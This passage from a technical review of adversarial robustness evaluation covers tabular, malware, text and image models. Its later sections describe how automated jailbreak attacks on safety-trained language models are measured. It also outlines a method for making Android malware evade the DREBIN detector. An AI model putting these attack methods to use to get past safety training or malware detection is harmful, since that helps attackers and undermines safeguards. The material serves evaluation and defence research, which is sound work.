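| Loans | 28 | 9 | 67.4% / 0.4% | 69.5% / 7.9% |
| Intensive-care patients | 186 | 31 | 79.8% / 5.3% | 75.5% / 45.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 96.0% / 0.0% | 95.3% / 95.3% |
| Windows malware | 24,222 | 7 | 99.0% / 97.0% | 95.0% / 94.0% |

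People wrote these rules from the definitions of the fields. Half of the phishing rules are inequalities. For example, a host name can't be longer than the full address. The other half are conditions, such as "if an address contains 'http', it must also contain a slash." The botnet rules cap the packet size and stop the attacker from reducing the number of connections. In the loan data, 19 fields belong to the lender, so the attacker can't change them.

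Some rules are only guesses about what is possible. The upper and lower limits in the loan data are the most extreme values in the training records, but a future applicant could ask for a larger loan than any in those records. A limit like this excludes valid attacks and makes the model look more robust than it is.

The accuracy figures cover only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or malware. A model that labelled everything "phishing" would score 100%, so the reader also needs the accuracy on harmless records.

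### Rules mined from data

Writing rules by hand takes knowledge of the field, so Ben-Tov and colleagues used a program to find them in the training records. It looks for combinations of conditions that almost never occur and treats each as forbidden. It keeps a rule if the violation rate is at most 1%, because real data contain mistakes.

They tested the mined rules in two ways on records of a bank's customers. First, they measured the share of real test records that obeyed all the rules. Then they took records that obeyed the mined rules, changed them to break a hand-written rule, and counted how often the changed records also broke at least one mined rule.

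| Rule set | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mining method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| CaFA, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| CaFA, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| CaFA, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

The chosen rule set rejects the records of about one real customer in nine, so an attack that obeys it can't produce records like theirs. It also accepts a quarter of the broken records, so some "successful attacks" may describe customers who can't exist. The largest rule set rejects every broken record, but it also rejects most of the bank's real customers.

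Even the handwritten rules in this comparison exclude unusual records along with impossible ones. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, which is true of 99.8% of the records. A married 40-year-old student is rare but possible, and an attacker may prefer rare records because the model was trained on few of them. Mining can't distinguish unusual records from impossible ones, since both are nearly absent from the data.

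How often the altered records obeyed the rules depended heavily on the attack. On a phishing dataset, with rules from the older mining method, only 3.3% of the records from a standard image attack obeyed the rules before repair, compared with 77.7% of CaFA's. After repair, all records from both attacks obeyed them, and 67.1% of the image attack's records also fooled the model, compared with 87.6% of CaFA's. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has since used CaFA on other models, noting that tables need more than the simple clipping that works for images.

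Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to build the pages. They took 11 real phishing sites that their detector had caught, ran the attack on each site's row, and edited the site by hand to match the result. For six of the 11, they built a working page that evaded the detector and looked the same as the original. Enforcing the mined rules gave no higher success rate than changing as few fields as possible, because the rules had missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links. Full compliance with a rule set is therefore weak evidence that an attack could be carried out, unless someone has checked the rules against real objects.

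### Two opposite errors

Adding validity rules shrinks the set of inputs that can count as failures. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the model and obeys every rule. This change can't be smaller than the smallest one that fools the model when the rules are ignored. At any budget, robust accuracy over the valid records is therefore at least as high as over the whole ball, and counting impossible records as failures can make a model look less robust than it is.

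The opposite error, overestimating robustness, comes from running an attack that ignores the rules and then discarding its invalid output. Suppose a lender's model correctly rejects 1,000 applications. An attack that ignores the rules gets 900 of them approved, but only 10 of the altered records are valid. Robust accuracy is 10% if all 900 are counted and 99% if only the valid ones are. Another attack, which obeys the rules throughout its search, gets valid approvals for 400 of the applications, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. The 99% figure was too high because the first attack rarely tried a valid record.

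*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by attacking the same networks under different procedures. Its main score, PR-AUC, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks bad loans or fraudulent payments above the rest. A "valid flip" in the table is an altered record that changes the model's decision and obeys every rule. The valid-flip figures are averages over three runs.

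| Procedure | Loans: valid flips | Loans: PR-AUC | Card payments: valid flips | Card payments: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Attack ignores the rules | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Same attack, invalid records discarded | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Repair after every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repair, and only fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

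On the loans, discarding the invalid records made the network look almost untouched by the attack, with a score of 0.306. Repairing them during the search produced thousands of valid attacks and brought the score back down to 0.105. On the card payments, an attacker limited to valid records and to fields that customers control could hardly damage the network, because they couldn't change most of the fields it relied on. The attack without rules had made the network look nearly useless, with a score of 0.075.

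Limiting the attack to fewer fields raised the number of valid flips on loans from 2,071 to 2,832, although the attack changed about 2,830 decisions in both cases. With more fields available, about a quarter of the changed records were still invalid after the repair step, which fixed the instalment formula but not the other rules. The limit probably stopped the attack from breaking those other rules.

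The procedure that Zeng and colleagues published cuts each record back to the budget and then repairs it, but doesn't include a second check of its size. Some of the 2,832 records may therefore be slightly over the limit, though such a small excess could hardly explain a rise from 3.7.

The choice of procedure can also change which model looks best. In a separate test on card payments, when the attack ignored the rules, a simple neural network ranked first of three models and XGBoost, which is built from decision trees, ranked last. Discarding invalid records reversed the order. A tester also cannot fix an unconstrained score with a standard correction, because across the TabularBench models with ordinary training, accuracy under attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to accuracy under attacks that obeyed them.

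An attack that obeys the rules from the start can still be weak. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, CAPGD left TabNet's accuracy unchanged at 96.1%, while MOEVA reduced it to 0.0% under the same rules. The benchmark counts an invalid attack output as a correct answer by the model, so a tester who ran only CAPGD would have reported that TabNet was very robust. The accuracy of another network, RLN, was 94.0% when MOEVA ran for 100 generations, below 40% at 200 and zero at 1,000.

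### What rules do to a certificate

A certificate for a whole norm ball also covers every valid record inside it, so the proof doesn't have to include the validity rules. But certification may fail because of a record that can't exist, and a certificate doesn't cover valid records outside the ball.

The loan shows both problems. Divide the amount by 40,000 and the instalment by 1,600, and suppose that a model approves applications whose score is positive:

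score = −10 × amount + 10 × instalment + constant

The model rejects the loan of 10,000 with a score of −0.2. Within an L-infinity ball of size ε, the worst-case change lowers the amount by ε and raises the instalment by ε, which increases the score by 20ε. The rejection is therefore certified for any ε below 0.01, and an ε of 0.01 is a change of 400 in the amount.

No valid loan can change in that way if the rate and term stay the same, because a smaller loan has a smaller instalment. Lowering the amount by ε lowers the instalment by 0.83ε, so the score rises by only 1.7ε. The model keeps rejecting valid records until ε is about 0.118, which is a cut of 4,700 in the loan amount. The certificate is correct, but its radius is nearly twelve times smaller than valid records allow. An applicant who asks for 5,000 instead of 10,000 gets approved, with a valid record far outside the certified ball.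 The smaller loan may deserve approval, so this isn't necessarily a mistake.

Leaving out fields that the attacker can't change can make a certificate more useful. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* does this for network traffic by sorting the fields into three groups. Attackers set some directly, such as packet sizes and the destination port. They influence others, such as the average timing of a whole connection, only through sustained behaviour. They can't control the rest, such as the number of bytes the other computer sends back. The certificate covers only changes to the fields that attackers set directly, which are 14 of 25 in one dataset and 25 of 82 in another.

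The method is a form of randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. Adding noise only to the fields an attacker can change raised one model's certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05 from 4% to 76%. Most of that gain came from an unfair comparison, because the model had trained on noise in those fields only. A model trained on noise in every field reached 57% when the certificate covered every field. On the second dataset, a model trained and certified with noise in every field reached 99%, compared with 82% for the new method.

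The study also certified models on random sets of the same number of fields. These models averaged 72.0%, compared with 70.0% for models certified on the attacker's fields. Since the attacker's fields don't give a higher score, the reason to use them is that a proof about random fields doesn't match anything a real attacker does.

Covering an L-infinity attacker is also easier with fewer fields, because the L2 radius needed grows with the square root of the number of fields. If the attacker can change all 82 fields by up to 0.05 each, the required radius is 0.453, about the largest the method could certify at its main noise setting. The required radius falls to 0.25 for the 25 fields, and the two models tested had certified accuracies of 65% and 100% at that radius.

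The certified ball still contains impossible records, because the noise changes each field independently. For instance, some combinations of the average gap between packets and the variation in those gaps can't occur. Including impossible records makes the certificate stricter than necessary, as in the loan example, but it is still correct.

The valid changes that the certificate leaves out are a more serious problem. A TCP flag, a one-bit marker in a packet's header, is either 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of size 1. That is more than twice the largest radius available at the main noise setting, yet an attacker can flip the flag at will. The certificate also assumes that every field outside the chosen group stays the same. An attacker who sends more packets may change the average timing of the connection, which Pierazzi and colleagues would call a side effect. The new record is then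 outside the certified set, even if each intended change was tiny.

### Why size is the wrong limit for malware

A malicious program stays malicious no matter how much harmless code someone adds, as long as the original code still runs. Its correct label depends on what it does, and nobody compares it with an earlier version. A large enough change to a photograph, by contrast, turns it into a picture of something else.

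Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on this basis for Android programs. Their target, DREBIN, is a linear classifier that records which of a long list of components, such as permissions and web addresses, a program contains. The attack searches harmless programs for code containing a component that makes DREBIN more likely to classify a program as harmless. It copies that code into the malicious program, along with everything the code needs to run. It never removes anything, so the malicious part stays intact. In tests on a collection of about 170,000 programs, the attack took a few minutes on average to produce a version that evaded detection.

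It also evaded a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more components. Those extra changes take little effort because the attack adds components automatically.

An L0 budget suits this attacker poorly because it allows the removal of components, which might stop the program from working, and forbids large additions, which the attacker can easily make. The limits that matter are those Pierazzi and colleagues list. An earlier attack changed very little, only adding entries to a program's list of permissions, but a tool that looks for unused permissions could have removed every added entry.

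TabularBench allowed an L2 change of only 0.5 in its malware task. If a column records the presence of a library as 0 or 1, adding a single library is a change of 1, which exceeds that limit. The small limit may explain why all five networks kept at least 93% accuracy under attack after ordinary training, which makes malware look like the safest of the five tasks. The data come from Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose realistic attack moved files much further than PGD did and left a different model at 76.3%.

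A better test for malware would fix the list of edits the attacker can make and the time available, but not limit the size of the change. The tester would run each altered program to confirm that it still does its damage, strip out unused code, and only then use the model to classify the result.

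## Setting limits for text and language models

An attack can change a photograph too slightly for people to notice, but a reader can always tell two different sentences apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A tester therefore can't set a budget for text that keeps changes below the point where people notice. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed, for example from positive to negative when a model labels reviews.

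| Review | Words changed | Characters changed | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series is not boring in its second season | – | – | positive |
| The series is now boring in its second season | 1 | 1 | negative |
| This show is never dull during its second season | 5 | about 20 | positive |

A budget of one word allows the reversal and forbids the harmless rewrite. Any budget large enough for the rewrite also allows the reversal.

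Morris and colleagues list four things a tester might require instead of a norm bound: the same meaning, correct grammar, a small number of edits, and no sign of tampering. The threat model decides which of them apply. A plagiarist needs correct grammar, but someone sharing a pirated document can leave visible alterations. An edit can also preserve the meaning but change the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English.

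### What each limit misses

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It works for texts of different lengths, which Lp norms don't, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review article, treats it as a sound basis for robustness proofs on text. The original review above has 45 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, one edit can produce 2,412 texts: 1,170 by replacement, 1,197 by insertion and 45 by deletion. Two edits can produce roughly three million. Most of the 2,412 contain typing errors that a reader would correct, but one reverses the review's meaning.

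Many attacks replace whole words and use a similarity check to try to keep the meaning. The check compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words or sentences. Such checks can be very lenient. In one film review, an attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike".

A third kind of limit caps how many tokens (the words or pieces of words a language model reads) an attacker can add. The original text stays intact, but adding "said nobody" to the end of the review reverses its meaning.

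A tester can also draw an ordinary L2 ball in embedding space, but the points in it need not correspond to any text. Suppose "not" has the embedding (0, 0) and the nearest other word is at (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1. A ball of radius 0.5 around "not" then contains no other word, so a proof for that ball covers no altered text, and any successful attack inside it uses an input nobody can type. Inserting a word is a large change by this measure because it shifts every later word by one position. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, note that certificates in embedding space typically do not cover edits of any size.

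A larger region can fail in the opposite way, by including too many texts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) considers a box in embedding space wide enough for any single-character replacement at any position. This box must allow every character at every position, so it contains every text of the same length.

Fluency limits reject text that a grammar checker flags or to which a language model assigns a low probability. They may reject a misspelled review that anyone could read, while a fluent sentence such as "The series is now boring" passes easily.

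### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

They then tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between the original and altered sentences to 0.98, and ran a grammar checker on each change. The attack targeted a version of BERT, a widely used language model, that had been trained to classify reviews.

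| Reviews | Meaning rating: original / strict limits | Attack success: original / strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% / 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% / 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% / 10.6% |

The same model looks almost defenceless under one set of limits and fairly robust under the other. Results under the strict limits may overstate its robustness, because high thresholds also reject some genuine synonyms, and attacks that only swap words don't test full paraphrases.

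Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. In its original paper, TextFooler had a higher success rate than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported more favourable results. People's labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs from a reasoning task. A review can change its meaning and still be positive, so these results are consistent with the low ratings for meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured both labels and meaning in a survey of 378 people. For TextFooler, people gave 85.9% of the altered reviews their original label,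 but rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. Testing a classifier requires knowing whether the label is preserved, while preservation of meaning matters more for a translation system.

Across the nine attacks in the survey, people gave the original label to 71.9% of altered texts, with a range from 55.4% to 87.5%. They also disagreed with the original label on 11.2% of untouched texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people kept the original label. For these short English reviews, at least, capping the number of changed words was therefore a poor way to preserve the correct label. Automatic grammar checks were no substitute for human judgment either. A checker found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

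Newer work often uses a language model instead of people to judge whether altered texts keep their meaning. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, and the best of five attacks scored 66.2% on film reviews. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether two texts meant the same, the judge's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but this level of agreement leaves many borderline cases.

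### Certificates for edits and substitutions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built small networks that limit how much one character edit can change the scores. If the predicted label leads by m and one edit can reduce the lead by at most G, the certified radius is m/G, rounded down. With a lead of 2.4 and G = 1, the certified radius is two edits.

They could also calculate exact robust accuracy at one edit by trying every possible edited text, up to 85,686 for a single news item. For each dataset, the table shows the version of their network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

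| Dataset | Accuracy | One edit: certified / exact / under attack | Two edits: certified / under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% / 62.1% / 62.2% | 13.9% / 46.5% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.7% | 18.7% / 45.2% / 45.3% | 1.8% / 26.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% / 67.4% / 67.4% | 5.9% / 59.8% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% / 92.0% / 92.0% | 75.3% / 79.3% |

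With one edit allowed, the attack's estimate is almost exactly right, but the certified figure is far too low on three of the datasets. Making a network certifiable also lowers its accuracy. On SST-2, ordinarily trained networks of the same design reached 86% to 89% accuracy but had no certificates, while the certifiable versions reached 63% to 67%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. The method doesn't yet cover transformers, the design behind current language models.

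Huang and colleagues certify a transformer, RoBERTa, with a version of randomized smoothing that deletes random tokens before each vote instead of adding noise. Two texts that differ by one token become identical once that token is deleted, so their votes can't differ much. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens, and holds with a stated level of confidence. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and still be understood, so the method deletes a larger share of theirs. This raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2%.

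It also increased the median number of texts covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five extra edits, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, report radii for ChatGPT-3.5 when an attacker replaces words. Their program hides random words, fills the gaps with similar ones, and takes a vote over 1,000 versions. If the text has n words and each version keeps s of them, then changing d words can affect at most this share of the versions:

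$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

The other versions hide every changed word. In its basic form, the rule certifies a label if its lead, as a share of the votes, is more than 2Δ. For a 20-word text with 4 words kept, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. Even a unanimous vote, with a lead of 1, can therefore certify a label against at most two changed words.

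The average radius was 1.58 words on film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on school maths problems. These figures are weaker than proofs about the original text, because the program measures the radius after a language model has shortened the input to its most important words, and an attacker's change could affect which words the model keeps. The proof also requires the filled-in words to be independent of the hidden ones, and a synonym of a hidden word is not independent of it.

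Smoothing reduces accuracy less when the attacker can write in only part of the prompt. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applied smoothing to a classifier that takes text and images together. Randomly replacing a quarter of the tokens anywhere in the prompt lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%, while replacing only tokens added at the end left it at 95%. The second version offers no protection if an attacker rewrites the prompt itself.

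As with the altered digits, a valid certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. A one-character certificate for the review at the start of this section would prove that the model gives "not boring" and "now boring" the same label. Replacing "five" with "six" in a maths problem usually changes the solution, so a model with a one-word certificate would be wrong on at least one version. Edit certificates are better suited to classifying news by topic, because changing one letter rarely turns a sports report into a business report. For sentiment, a tester can restrict replacements to synonyms that people have checked.

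### When any prompt is allowed

Rando and colleagues explain why distance limits don't carry over to general-purpose language models. Image tests limit how far an input can be from the original photograph because the correct label depends on that photograph. But a model that should never help someone build a weapon should refuse however the person words the request. There is no original prompt to measure distance from, so researchers usually allow any prompt.

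A test that allows any input includes trivial cases. For example, a user can paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues find no general standard for excluding such cases.

They consider the failure equally hard to define. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a failure, even if it contains nothing dangerous. People without expertise also struggle to tell whether a set of instructions would work. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful outputs that the judge also misses.

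Some studies report better agreement about failures than this suggests. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same verdict on 93.4% of 700 model outputs. Raw agreement can overstate reliability, though, because it includes agreement by chance. If nine outputs in ten were harmless, two people assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations* reports kappa, which corrects for chance. Its two raters reached 0.79 on whether the model had made something up and 0.63 on whether two texts meant the same. In that study at least, the failure was easier to agree on than the admissible set, although whether a model made something up is a narrower question than whether its output is harmful.

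### Limiting attempts and computation

A tester who can't limit the prompts can still limit the attacker's effort, most simply by capping the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

Some attempts also take more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs, so an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion, or 4 TFLOPs.

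The experiment tested models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts per request, and repeated each test ten times. One automated attack used gradients, another used a second language model, and a third used fixed templates. A language model judged the outputs. Risk is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, and plotting it against the average computation spent gives a risk-compute curve. The table shows the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk, followed by the risk after ten attempts.

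| Model | Gradient attack | Second-model attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, before safety training | 59 / 100% | 11 / 100% | 9 / 100% |
| Tulu3, trained on example answers | not reached / 31% | not reached / 42% | 52 / 50% |
| Tulu3, then trained on preferences | 521 / 52% | 80 / 75% | 41 / 67% |
| Tulu3, after final reinforcement learning | 504 / 54% | 72 / 79% | 26 / 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached / 36% | 31 / 98% | 21 / 86% |
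| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 / 67% | 45 / 75% | 25 / 83% |

Tulu3 was most resistant to attack in the middle of its training and less resistant at the end. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to attack by two methods but easier by the gradient method, so a tester who ran only one attack could have concluded either that the training helped or that it hurt. Averages over requests also hide weak spots, since the computation needed to attack a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

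Under the gradient attack, reaching 50% risk took 20 times as much computation for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 0.5 billion. Most of that increase arises because the larger model takes 14 times as much computation to run, so needing more computation for an attack doesn't always mean that the model resists better.

The absolute totals also need caution because they appear to leave out the judge's computation. By the paper's formula, its 8-billion-parameter judge would use about 32 TFLOPs to read a typical 2,000-token input, yet several totals in the table are smaller. Including the judge would raise those totals and narrow the gap between small and large models. A compute budget should therefore specify whether it counts computation by the attacker, the target model, or the judge.

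These figures are for three particular attacks, and a more efficient attack would need less computation. Counting FLOPs also leaves out human effort, which matters because Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do.

A limit on an attacker's effort protects a system only if someone enforces it. A company that runs its own model can block an account after ten suspicious requests, but the attacker may open another. If the model can be downloaded, the company has no way to count the attempts.

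## Running an attack test and reading its result

Most published robust accuracy figures come from a program that searches the norm ball for inputs the model misclassifies. The reliability of such a figure depends on how well the program searched and whether it stayed inside the ball.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search on images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which the botnet and malware experiments above also used. It relies on the gradient, which lists how fast the model's loss rises as each pixel value increases. Each round of PGD has three steps.

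1. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Compare the result with the original image and cut any change larger than the budget back to the budget.
3. Move any pixel value below 0 up to 0, and any value above 1 down to 1.

For an L-infinity budget, the whole round is

$$x_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,\,1]}\Big(\text{clip}_{[x_0-\varepsilon,\; x_0+\varepsilon]}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)\Big)$$

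where x₀ is the original image and x_k is the image after k rounds. For an L2 budget, the second step instead shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length.

On image C from the parts camera, with a budget of 0.11 and α = 0.04, PGD needs three rounds.

| Round | Image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.60) | 0.90 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44, 0.26, 0.56) | 0.54 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48, 0.22, 0.52) | 0.18 |
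| 3 | (0.39, 0.51, 0.19, 0.49) | −0.09 |

In round 3 the total change would have been 0.12, so the second step cut it to 0.11. The third step changed nothing here, but if the third pixel had started at 0.05, the second step would have left it at −0.06 and the third would have raised it to 0. A thousand random draws from the same box usually miss this error.

A linear classifier is easy to attack because its gradient points the same way everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the search can get stuck at an image where every small step lowers the loss, even though an error exists elsewhere in the ball. Testers therefore run PGD several times from random points in the ball, called random restarts, and count the model as wrong on an image if any run finds an error.

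### Why a failed search proves so little

PGD with 50 rounds and five restarts examines about 250 images in each ball. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. Correct answers on 250 of them prove nothing about the rest without a proven limit on how quickly the model's output changes from one image to the next. PGD picks its images by following the loss upwards, so its failure is better evidence of robustness than the failure of 250 random draws. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the gradient leads to higher loss.

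### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. It uses several because one can succeed where another gets stuck. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other reduces the correct class's lead in the model's raw scores. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point where the label changes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the input and keeps the ones that help the attack.

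*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust image models, includes a small example on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 of them correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 58%. The first APGD attack made it misclassify 19 of the 46, and the second made it misclassify one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct, or 52%. With all four attacks and the full test set, the same model scores 59.53%, so 50 images give only a rough estimate.

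AutoAttack needs no tuning, which makes results from different teams comparable. The drawback is that it runs the same attacks on every defence, however unusual.

### The RobustBench ranking in 2026

The project's collection of downloadable models had these leaders in May 2026.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Model dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
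| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

An ordinarily trained network scores 0.00% in all three rankings. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose disputed images came up earlier, leads the first ranking. The best CIFAR-10 score under L-infinity rose from 59.53% for models from 2019 to 65.87% for 2020, 71.07% for 2023 and 73.71% for 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity and 20 under L2, none from after 2024. The ranking depends on submissions, so better models may exist outside it.

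Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness in their answers, and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also welcome results from custom attacks, and want the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

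### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

An attack at a fixed budget gives one point on the robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, because it looks for the smallest change that causes an error on each image:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the model mislabels } x+\delta \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

One way to search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds is to run PGD with a budget that shrinks after each success and grows after each failure.

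The model misclassified one of the five images from the parts camera before the attack. The other four had L-infinity distances of 0.300, 0.117, 0.100 and 0.050. Those distances give the following curve.

| Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.05 to just under 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.1 to just under 0.117 | 40% |
| 0.117 to just under 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.3 or more | 0% |

The earlier test at 0.11 gave 40%, but a test at 0.12 would have given half that.

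When the attack finds an error at some distance, it may have missed a closer one. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true curve, just as accuracy under a fixed-budget attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues measured curves for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, in each of the four norms. For each model and norm, they ran several minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 test images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. With 12,000 queries, each a forward or backward pass through the network, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack at the customary budget on 29 of the 30 models under L2, 20 under L1 and 13 under L-infinity. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model under L2, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new attacks. AutoAttack is therefore hard to beat under L-infinity, where people use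 it most, but it can overstate robustness by several points under other norms.

### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

Yet they saw only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the customary budget. Most of the ranking changes on ImageNet therefore probably happened at smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy matters more, or at budgets so large that nearly every model's accuracy was close to zero and the order depended on a few images. A single ranking at 4/255 may be a fair guide to rankings at somewhat larger L-infinity budgets, but not at smaller ones.

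The table shows that pair and another that crossed under L2. The last column is a score for the whole curve, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy at the customary budget | Whole-curve index |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2: trained for L-infinity | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2: trained for L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity: first model | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity: second model | 45.3% | 74.1% |

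At an L2 budget of 0.5, the first CIFAR-10 model leads by more than 11 points, but over the whole curve it is slightly behind.

Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index compares each model with a hypothetical best model. For each image, this model's distance is the largest that any real model in the group achieved.

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{area under the model's curve}}{\text{area under the imaginary best model's curve}}$$

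The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance over all test images, counting 0 for images the model gets wrong without an attack. The index is therefore a ratio of two averages. Suppose three models have these distances on three images.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Image 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
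| Average | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.127 |
| Index | 37% | 39% | 63% | |

Without R in the group, P and Q would score 74% and 79%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because both averages are divided by the same number. The index also depends on the norm and on the strength of the attacks, since a weak attack gives distances that are too large.

R has the highest index because of one very large distance. At a budget of 0.03, it is right on only one image in three, while P and Q are each right on two, so R is the easiest target for an attacker limited to small changes. The index also counts robustness at budgets where the correct label may have changed. Using the index doesn't require choosing one budget, but when the attacker's budget is known, the curve at that budget is more useful.

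The choice of norm can matter even more. These are three of the CIFAR-10 models, at the customary budgets.

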